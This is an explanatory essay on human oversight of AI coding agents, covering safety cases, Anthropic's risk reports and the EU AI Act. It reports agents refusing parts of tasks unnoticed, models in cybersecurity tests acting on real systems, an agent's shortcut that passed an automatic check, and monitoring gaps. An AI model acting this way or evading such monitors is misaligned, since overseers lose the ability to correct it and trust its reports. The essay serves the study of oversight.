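# Who Supervises Deployed AI Agents, and Why It Matters

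## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes many steps toward a goal by using tools, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Current agents generally pair a large language model, which turns a goal stated in ordinary words into a plan, with software that carries out the plan on files, databases and websites. An agent's mistake may delete a file or send an email before anyone can check it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it. Companies that build and use agents therefore count on a person to notice mistakes and to stop or correct them. Some laws and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) also depend on such a person. That person is the overseer, whatever their job title. Often the overseer is the user, who has to supervise the agent while using it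 to do their own work, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents on their own projects. One was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the backend of a blog, the part that stores and serves the posts, to the database system PostgreSQL. This is an ordinary job, but parts of it can be hard to undo. A developer might ask for such a move in a single sentence. The agent would then read the existing code, design the new tables, write a script to copy the old posts, change the blog's queries and run the tests. It might also drop every comment that contains an accented letter, run the script on the live site instead of a test copy, or delete the old database before anyone has checked the new one.

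### Where a person can step in

The developer can set limits before the run starts. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. For the blog, such a list would include the old database. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules of this kind block an action in every mode of Claude Code, including the mode that skips nearly all other checks. However, they cover only the accidents somebody thought of in advance. The developer can also ask for a plan first. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes, and normally it cannot edit anything until the developer approves. A developer who sees "remove old database" as step four can strike that step in a few seconds.

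During the run, the developer can approve or refuse single actions. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that lets it work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when it needs to go outside it. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises organizations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Deleting the original database would need approval under this advice, though copying the posts into an empty test database probably would not.

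A person no longer has to answer these requests. Most users of Claude Code now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the requests go back to the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex, which its *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the agent's limits don't change. Auto mode is one form of auto-approve, the general name for settings that let an agent act without asking the user before each step. These settings give the developer fewer chances to step in, so more depends on the limits set beforehand and the check at the end.

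The developer can also watch the run without waiting for the agent to ask something, by following the log of actions or the agent's running account of its reasoning, and can pause or stop it. Watching matters most in long tasks, where an early wrong assumption can affect all the work that follows.

Auditing comes last. The developer reads the diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code), runs the tests, and perhaps counts the comments in both databases. An audit can reveal that the accented comments are missing, but the developer can recover them only if the agent hasn't already deleted the old database.

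Researchers divide this work in slightly different ways. Dhanorkar and her co-authors treat setting limits and planning together with the agent as separate kinds of oversight, while Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, put both under "steering" and count approvals as part of monitoring. Park and colleagues start from an older scheme by Thomas Sheridan, who studied the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots and named five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For coding agents, they list seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (turning the developer's repeated guidance into something reusable). Waiting is now a separate stage, and teaching has moved from before the run to after the review, presumably because developers often discover what their instructions lacked only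 when they see the results.

### What an overseer needs

Oversight takes more than having a person at each of these points. Passi and Singh observe that the user lets the agent decide how to reach a goal as well as act on it. The agent can depart from the goal when it makes a plan, or from the plan when it carries it out. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for catching such failures.

- **Knowledge**: the overseer understands what the agent can and cannot do, how it tends to fail, and what its controls are for.
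- **Observation**: the overseer can see enough of the work, which includes the intermediate steps, the assumptions and the tools as well as the final output.
- **Control**: the overseer can direct the agent in ways that matter, for instance by restricting its data and tools or by forbidding a course of action.
- **Intervention**: the overseer can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent in time.

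Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh complain that builders tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts first, because a prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done. A developer gains little from an "approve" button if they cannot tell whether the migration script points at the live site or the test copy.

In one case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, the output alone would have been misleading. The laboratory was testing how well agents do routine research tasks, and one task was to compare, from video, how fast fruit flies moved near a small LED light when it was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, so an automatic check would have passed them. When the team reviewed the run,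 they found that the agent had used one fly with a great deal of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the same shortcut could have given a wrong number on another set of flies.

To find this error, the team needed a record of the run (observation) and had to know why biologists average per fly (knowledge). Someone with only the output file would have seen nothing wrong, and someone without training in the field might have missed the shortcut even with the full record. The scientists could also have used more control by spelling out every step in the instructions, but they worried that they would then be doing the scientific part of the work themselves, when the test was meant to find out whether the agent could do it.

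These conditions mostly concern what the system and the workplace give the overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a list that puts more weight on the person. An overseer is effective, they argue, if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation, including what to do about it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to Passi and Singh's control, and epistemic access covers both knowledge and observation. Self-control and fitting intentions go beyond Passi and Singh's conditions. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles where nothing ever happens may be unable to stay attentive, however good the screens are, and someone who does not care about the risk will not use the stop button. Mitchell and colleagues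 conclude that in practice the overseer must want to do the job well, be competent, and work in a place that rewards doing it well. Whether an overseer meets these requirements depends a good deal on how they came to have the role.

### Three routes into the role

A volunteer is an overseer who chose to use the AI tool. A mandated user is a worker whose employer requires or measures AI use. An assigned reviewer has to check agent output that someone else asked for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes overseers as typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. An organization that chooses overseers carefully may well find such people, but becoming an overseer in any of these three ways doesn't guarantee either kind of expertise.

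In one example from Anthropic, a team at Adobe runs agents that build and check pricing and promotional pages, and engineers receive finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting a reviewer's acceptance. An engineer who receives one from a run they did not start is an assigned reviewer. In another example, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. With a default like that, the employer makes the first decision about how supervision will work, but employees do not become mandated users, because the default does not require them to use the agent.

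One person can take more than one route, even in the same day. A programmer may choose to use an agent on her own project in the morning and review the output of a colleague's agent in the afternoon. If her employer starts counting how often she uses the tool, she becomes a mandated user without changing anything she does. The labels describe a person's relation to a particular piece of work, so a study that sorts workers into three fixed categories will misclassify some of them.

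Comparing the groups is harder than sorting them, because of selection effects. A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who enters them, and not from what happens to them afterwards. Take a village choir. Its members score 80 out of 100 on a singing test and their neighbours score 50. It would be rash to credit the rehearsals with all 30 points, because people who sing well are more likely to join choirs. Suppose that the members had scored 70 on the day they joined and that the neighbours have stayed at 50 throughout. Then

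difference now = difference at entry + difference in change since entry

or 30 = 20 + 10. Selection accounts for 20 points, and the remaining 10 arose after the members joined, from rehearsing or from whatever else changed for them in that time. The sum works only if the same singers take the test both times. If the weakest members leave during the year, the choir's average rises although nobody has learned anything.

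The same problem affects any question about overseers. If volunteers miss more errors than mandated users do, the reason could be that trusting people are the ones who volunteer. Or months without problems could have made careful people trusting, and the same will happen to mandated users in time. An employer would respond to the first by choosing different people, and to the second with breaks, rotation or practice. Researchers also select the people they study. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately interviewed only developers who used agents for work at least once a week, which excluded anyone who had tried an agent, disliked it and stopped. Assigned reviewers are selected in yet another way, because a manager usually picks them, perhaps for their skill and perhaps because they had time.

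### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of an agent's harmful or wrong actions that the overseer stops or corrects. To catch an error a person has to look at it, recognize it as an error, and do something about it. Each step presupposes the one before, so the probabilities multiply:

catch rate = P(looks) × P(recognizes the error, given looking) × P(acts, given recognizing)

In a hypothetical example, an overseer looks at half of an agent's wrong actions, recognizes 60% of those as wrong, and acts on 90% of the ones they recognize. Their catch rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The catch rate can never exceed the lowest of these three rates. Getting this overseer to look at every wrong action would double the catch rate to 0.54, while giving them full power to act would raise it only to 0.30.

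Whether someone looks at an agent's work depends largely on their attitude. A person who trusts the agent, or does not much care how the work turns out, opens fewer diffs. Approval fatigue also makes people look less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this term for what happens when people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. An approval is therefore poor evidence that someone looked at the work. Authority matters because it affects how much time a reviewer has. Someone with ten minutes to review a thousand lines will skip most of them, whatever their attitude. Skill helps a reviewer use that time well. An experienced database developer, for example, goes straight to the deletion step.

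Recognizing an error depends mainly on skill, as the case of the flies shows, and skill can decline when the agent does most of the work. Attitude still matters because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to trust the outputs of AI systems without sufficient scrutiny. This bias can keep people from looking at all, but it can also lead someone who reads a faulty line to accept it because the machine wrote it. Unlike approval fatigue, it can set in without a long run of requests. Authority matters to the extent that it brings access, since a reviewer who receives the finished code without the log of the run cannot recognize an error that only the log would reveal.

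To act on a problem, an overseer needs most of all the authority to reject the pull request, halt the run or insist that it start again. A junior engineer may see that a senior colleague's agent has done bad work and still let it through. Acting also depends on attitude, because the overseer has to think an objection is worth the delay and the argument. Making the correction work takes skill, since a clumsy attempt to restore a database can do more damage than the original mistake.

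A fair comparison of overseers counts both the errors each one catches and the sound actions each one blocks. An overseer who rejects every action catches every error but gets no work out of the agent.

The factors also do not transfer from one group to another. Suppose that half of a team are experts who look at 25% of the wrong actions and recognize 80% of the errors they look at, and that the other half are novices who look at 75% and recognize 20%. Everyone acts on what they recognize. The team's average rates are 50% for looking and 50% for recognizing, which suggests a catch rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual rate is 0.175, because the novices do most of the looking and recognize fewer of the errors they look at. Multiplying how often surveyed volunteers check their agents by another group's score on an error-finding test would therefore not give either group's catch rate.

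## What do safety cases and laws assume about the overseer?

A developer who argues that an agent is safe to release relies on the overseer's catch rate, whether or not anyone has measured it. So does a lawmaker who allows a risky system only if someone watches it.

### How a safety case works

Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms long before anyone wrote one for AI. A safety case consists of a claim about a particular system in a particular use, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The evidence is whatever people have measured or recorded, such as test results, logs and incident reports. To make the argument, the writers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones and explain why the main claim follows if they all hold. A critic can then doubt one piece of evidence, or accept all the evidence and deny that the smaller claims establish the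 main one.

Suppose that a hosting company wants to offer its customers an agent that moves blog databases, and claims that the agent will almost never destroy the only copy of a blog. For that to happen, the agent has to try to delete the original too early, the deny list has to miss the attempt, and the customer has to let it through. The company therefore needs three smaller claims, with invented numbers here:

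- The agent rarely tries. In 10,000 trial runs it tried 100 times, or 1%.
- The deny list blocks most attempts. In the trials it blocked 90 of the 100.
- A person will notice and stop the rest. The company puts this at 95%.

The chance of losing a blog is then

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 moves. Trials support the first two numbers. Behind the third there may be nothing more than a confirmation screen and the hope that customers read it. If customers in fact stop only 27% of these deletions, the chance becomes 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.73 = 0.00073, or about one in 1,400. The company would lose nearly fifteen times as many blogs, with the same agent and the same deny list.

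The 95% figure also has to hold for the ten attempts that got past the deny list. Those may well be oddly worded commands, which a customer is more likely to miss than a plain command to delete the database. To support its claim, the company could plant oddly worded deletion commands in trial runs and measure how often customers stop them.

### Which people Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example of this type. Its main claim is that the model does not pose a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The safeguards it covers include informal monitoring by Anthropic's staff during ordinary use, automatic monitoring of Claude Code records after the event, monitoring of pull requests, and security monitoring. Users outside the company can tell Anthropic about problems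 through "reporting mechanisms". Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covers its AI systems more generally, has the same list.

The next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* records. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument claim by claim. The report is mainly concerned with misalignment, which means, roughly, processing inside the model that could affect its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for it. Anthropic breaks the risk into factors:

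risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nothing prevents

People who review the agent's work can reduce the last factor. Anthropic claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It is less confident about unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behavior. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Anthropic reasons partly that a model would have to think about a serious plan so much that it would get caught at least once. He isn't persuaded, because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehavior, and the dangerous kind might not look any different.

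Software does most of the detection. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an automated monitor followed by a second stage that removes false alarms. About 50 agent runs a week then reach researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from an AI that may be working against its developers. Roughly half of the text that agents process passes through the fuller version of the monitor at some point. Some agent use is not monitored, and there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off.

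Software largely determines which runs these researchers see. If the filters sent them 40% of the harmful runs, even a researcher who never made a mistake would catch only 40%. The figure of 50 runs a week measures their workload and doesn't show how many harmful runs they recognize when they see them.

Human review was even less prominent in April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, left it out of a one-line summary of the safeguards. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the document to make clear that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but long runs on a network are hard to test in a day. The most concerning behavior emerged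 only later, in monitored use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out.

Anthropic's safety cases therefore depend on human overseers less than one might expect, and those overseers are mostly Anthropic's own staff. The safety cases rely only slightly on customers' employees and end users, though other developers' safety cases may rely on them more.

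This is partly because the August report's main misalignment scenario, according to Mowshowitz, covers intentional harm and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. An agent that drops every comment with an accented letter has made an honest mistake, so a blog's owner would learn little about that risk from even a sound argument about misalignment. The owner, or whoever else is using the agent, still has to catch the mistake.

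### How the developer's own overseers performed

Events in 2026 give some evidence on whether Anthropic's staff notice problems, but not enough to calculate a catch rate. In one case from the August report, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task and the people running them did not realize. A manual review found the refusals three days later, according to a news story on Webull. The case is evidence that operators can miss problems, and weaker evidence that reviews catch them. The claim should also cover timing, because three days may be soon enough to discover an incomplete piece of research but not a deleted database.

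A more serious failure happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where models that were supposed to be working in a simulation acted on real systems. Drawing on Anthropic's own account, the office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office asked who was responsible for reviewing the logs. It is fair to ask the same of any safety case, because the claim that "a person will notice" is hard to test until someone names the person. Mowshowitz takes the late discovery as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice worse behavior.

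Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response. In the cybersecurity tests, a classifier now blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it kept some high-risk training environments closed until someone could review them by hand.

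A person who responds to alerts needs less patience than one who has to spot problems in a log, because a classifier detects possible problems for them. They still have to judge whether an alarm is real and, if it is, keep the task stopped. They also have to trust that the classifier raises an alarm when it should, which nobody can tell from the alarms alone.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had previously rated the risk as very low, and it attributes its greater uncertainty to the recent incidents. Mowshowitz reports that the August document includes Claude's review of the safety case. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but did not.

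### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives the overseer a much larger role. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. The main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and systems in regulated products under Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk under Annex III, but a coding agent that moves a blog would normally fall under neither annex.

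Article 14 is about design, and most of the work falls on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. In the hiring example, a recruiter assigned to oversee the agent must be able to understand its weaknesses (perhaps in judging foreign qualifications), watch for anomalies, interpret its rankings correctly, reject or reverse a ranking, and stop the agent in a safe state. These requirements are close to Passi and Singh's four conditions.

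Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the recruiter "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a recruiter can know about the bias and still accept the agent's first five names at the end of a long day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but can hardly check what the recruiter was thinking. The recruiter's employer, not the provider, decides how many applications she has to review.

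Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep its logs for at least six months. Otherwise they may organize oversight as they like, so an employer could appoint a recruiter who asked for the agent, one who has to use it, or one who only checks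 what it produces. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

The 2026 amendments left the sentence on competence and authority unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. They did weaken Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems, including coding agents. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced this to taking measures "to support the development of AI literacy", suited to people's knowledge and to the setting, and added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Lawmakers explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organization and was a particular burden on smaller ones. An employer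 who runs a sensible course may now comply even if some attendees learn very little.

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and the rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

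| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Make it possible for people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained and authorized people, and support them | The same dates |
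| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support AI literacy | 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |

At the end of 2026, the literacy duty is the only one of the three that organizations have to meet. Even after 2027, the high-risk rules will cover a system that was already in use only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must bring into line by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

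### Do oversight rules protect people?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He cites evidence that people cannot do what the rules ask of them. They find it hard to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they accept some of the bad and override some of the good. Yet the rule makes the algorithm look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed system because an official will check its decisions, and when the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In the hiring example, a recruiter who sees one application at a time is unlikely to discover that the agent ranks older applicants lower, but each ranking she signs counts as reviewed.

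Others have made parts of the same argument. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the economist Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person can satisfy a rule that requires only approval without understanding anything about the agent's output. Green would put the main burden on institutions. According to a summary of his proposal in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, the institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and the system's use would need democratic review and approval.

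There is still a reasonable case for keeping the rules. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so having an overseer doesn't excuse a faulty system, at least on paper. The rules also require a way to reverse a bad ranking and the authority to use it, and some employers would provide neither unless they had to. A regulator can check for both and ask to see the logs. People's ability to oversee a system also depends on time, training and design, which better rules could improve. Green was writing about algorithms in government, many of which advise an official on a single decision. We can only infer how far his evidence applies to someone supervising an agent through a hundred steps, though the longer task doesn't look easier.

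Much of this dispute depends on whether the promise of an overseer gets bad systems approved. Let H be the harm that a flawed system would do with nobody checking it, c the overseer's catch rate, and p the probability that the authorities would have rejected the system if they could not count on an overseer. Suppose also that they always accept a system that comes with one. Then

expected harm with the rule = (1 − c) × H

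expected harm without the rule = (1 − p) × H

and the rule increases harm whenever p is greater than c. With a catch rate of 27%, it does so if there is more than a 27% chance that the overseer tipped the decision. The sum leaves out the system's benefits and any sound decisions that the overseer wrongly reverses. It does suggest two ways to meet Green's objection. One is to raise the catch rate. The other is to stop officials from giving credit for an overseer whom nobody has tested, which is close to what Green wants.

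Lumbroso proposes that the overseer receive, with every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. If the hiring agent rejects an applicant for lacking a license, the record would show that a valid license would have changed the result, and a reviewer could check this by adding one to the file and running the agent again. He contrasts this with criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender and could depart from what it suggested. They did so in racially patterned ways, but the rules did not require them to give reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern came to light only in a later statistical study of many cases.

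Such records would help with some checks more than others. Lumbroso had AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language he did not need to read. He could test whether the app did what he wanted. He could also read and question the agents' reasons for their technical choices, but someone else would have had to verify those reasons. He presents the project as an illustration, and it doesn't show that recording reasons leads to fewer errors.

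### The overseer these documents assume

Anthropic's reports and the AI Act both leave the overseer's character largely implicit. Anyone who relies on "a person will notice and stop it" is counting on someone with most of these qualities:

- **Attentive**: looks at the work while there is still time to act, and goes on looking after months without trouble.
- **Competent**: knows the subject and the system well enough to recognize an error. Article 26 requires the "necessary" competence without saying how much that is.
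- **Skeptical**: treats the agent's output as possibly wrong. Article 14 goes only as far as awareness of automation bias.
- **Authorized**: can reject the work or stop the system, and has the employer's backing to do it.
- **Independent**: can reach a judgment without relying on the agent's own account or on people who gain from approval. The AI Act comes nearest to this in its rule that two people must verify a biometric match separately.

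## Who chooses to work with AI agents, and who declines?

Whether the people who supervise agents have these qualities depends partly on who volunteers. Most surveys ask about AI tools in general, mainly chatbots, so they describe the people who may take up agents better than the people who already have. Studies of software developers come closer to describing current users, and one had difficulty because developers did not want to give up AI.

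### Developers who refuse to work without AI

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a second study with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. The developers described each task from their own projects in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

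METR (2026) reported in February that, after more than 800 tasks, it did not trust its comparison of work done with and without AI. A growing share of developers would not take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to decline, but METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI.

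With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time over their tasks (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. To see why, suppose that a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and that AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is

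(60 × 5% + 40 × 50%) / 100 = 23%

If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps most, it becomes

(60 × 5% + 20 × 50%) / 80 ≈ 16%

Assigning tasks at random does not solve this, because developers remove the tasks before METR assigns any. Developers who decline to take part have the same effect if AI would have helped them more than it helped those who took part. That is likely but not certain, because some may decline only because they find the work unpleasant without AI, and METR's earlier study showed that developers judge their own time savings badly.

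A study of oversight would lose the same people if it asked them to work without an agent, for example to measure how many errors they make or find unaided. Their absence could skew the results a great deal, because the keenest users presumably run agents the most. For example, if ten keen users start 90 runs each a week and 90 other users start ten each, each group starts 900 runs. If the keen users catch 20% of the errors in their runs and the others catch 50%, and all runs contain equally many errors, the overall catch rate is 35%. A study that the keen users refuse to join would put it at 50%. If keen users instead catch more errors than the others, as they might after so much practice, the study would underestimate the rate. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues had the opposite gap, since they covered only regular users.

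METR is considering several changes, including shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks. Developers would then have no reason to withhold individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Fixed tasks look the most useful for studying oversight, because researchers could plant the same errors for every developer.

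### Who uses Claude Code, and how their sessions end

METR had to persuade people to take part, whereas Anthropic can study its users through their session records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model inferred the user's occupation from the transcript in about 70% of sessions. Software and mathematical jobs were the most common, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media, management, and science. Outside software, use grew fastest among managers, salespeople and lawyers.

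Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. In the blog example, the owner would decide to move to PostgreSQL, and Claude would choose most of the files, commands and code. Running the script on the live site is a mistake in carrying out the plan, so the owner would have to spot an error in a decision they had not made.

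Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. The rating has little to do with job titles. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions of similar kind, value, subject and date, by users in the same broad type of occupation. Working as a programmer made less difference, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%.

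Verified success means that Claude judged the user to have achieved their goal, and that the transcript contained at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or a saved code change. It does not measure how often users catch an agent's mistakes. A migration that loses every accented comment would probably count as a success if the tests passed and the owner saved the code. The fruit fly analysis might also count as one. A user who gives up after seeing that the agent is about to do something dangerous may count as a failure, even though they did what an overseer should do.

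The gap between novices and other users is also hard to interpret because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A session that goes smoothly may make the user look more expert than they are. The expertise rating also depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify and on whether they correct Claude or Claude corrects them, so it includes some of the checking that researchers studying oversight would want to measure separately. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but says the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

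Expertise probably helps. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Experts also give themselves more to check. One of their instructions typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. The records don't show how much of that output users read, or whether they chose Claude Code themselves or had employers who expected them to use it.

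### Who takes up AI at work

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked from January to April 2026 which Microsoft engineers accepted and which declined Copilot CLI, an optional coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Colleagues' use of the agent made the biggest difference. Engineers had 216% higher odds of trying it in a given week when more than a quarter of the people under their manager's manager had recently used it, compared with when none had. If 2% of engineers without such colleagues tried it in a week, about 6% of those with them would. Having a manager who used the agent raised the odds by 82%.

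Seniority mattered less. Junior engineers had about 13% lower odds of trying the agent than mid-level ones, and engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Years at the company made almost no difference. People who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the agent but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar tool. The engineers who had completed the most code changes beforehand were the most likely to keep using it.

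When engineers start using agents after their coworkers do, their coworkers' enthusiasm may not be the reason. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that similar engineers also tend to work together, and that a manager's use may amount to an unspoken instruction. An engineer who tries an agent the week after her manager does may feel obliged to, even if her use is officially voluntary.

Open encouragement is also strongly linked to use. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), covering 11 occupations that chatbots can readily assist, such as accounting, teaching and software development.

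| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

People who use a chatbot without any support are the clearest volunteers in these studies. Encouragement probably brings in a different sort of person. Humlum and Vestergaard use a simple economic model to explain that if workers adopt a tool according to how much they expect to gain, those who join only after encouragement gain less from it. They did not measure this effect separately, and users at encouraging workplaces reported larger benefits, so the encouragement itself may also have helped. Nobody knows whether people who join after encouragement check AI output more closely because they have doubts, or less closely because they care little about the tool.

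Encouragement to use AI depends on managers, whose support can weaken quickly. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed short videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, over 70% of whom already felt positive about AI. Of those who watched a two-minute video about job losses, roughly two in three scored below the control group's average on their intention to adopt or promote AI. A video about productivity made no significant difference on average.

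Rank and pay are more strongly linked to AI use in the wider American workforce than seniority was at Microsoft. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) draws on a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 employees. In early 2026, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI at least several times a week, compared with a little over 20% of staff without managerial duties. The share was nearly 46% among people earning $180,000 or more and about 19% among those earning under $48,000. Employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, though frequent users may also be more likely to notice a strategy. Trust in the organization's leaders had a much weaker link with use and, unlike trust in an agent, doesn't bear directly on whether somebody checks the agent's work.

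Younger people use AI more. In South Korea, where 51.8% of workers use generative AI for their work, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found the highest rates among people in their 20s and 30s and among graduates. The slightly lower uptake by junior engineers at Microsoft is compatible with this, since mid-level and senior staff can be the keenest users of agents even in a young workforce.

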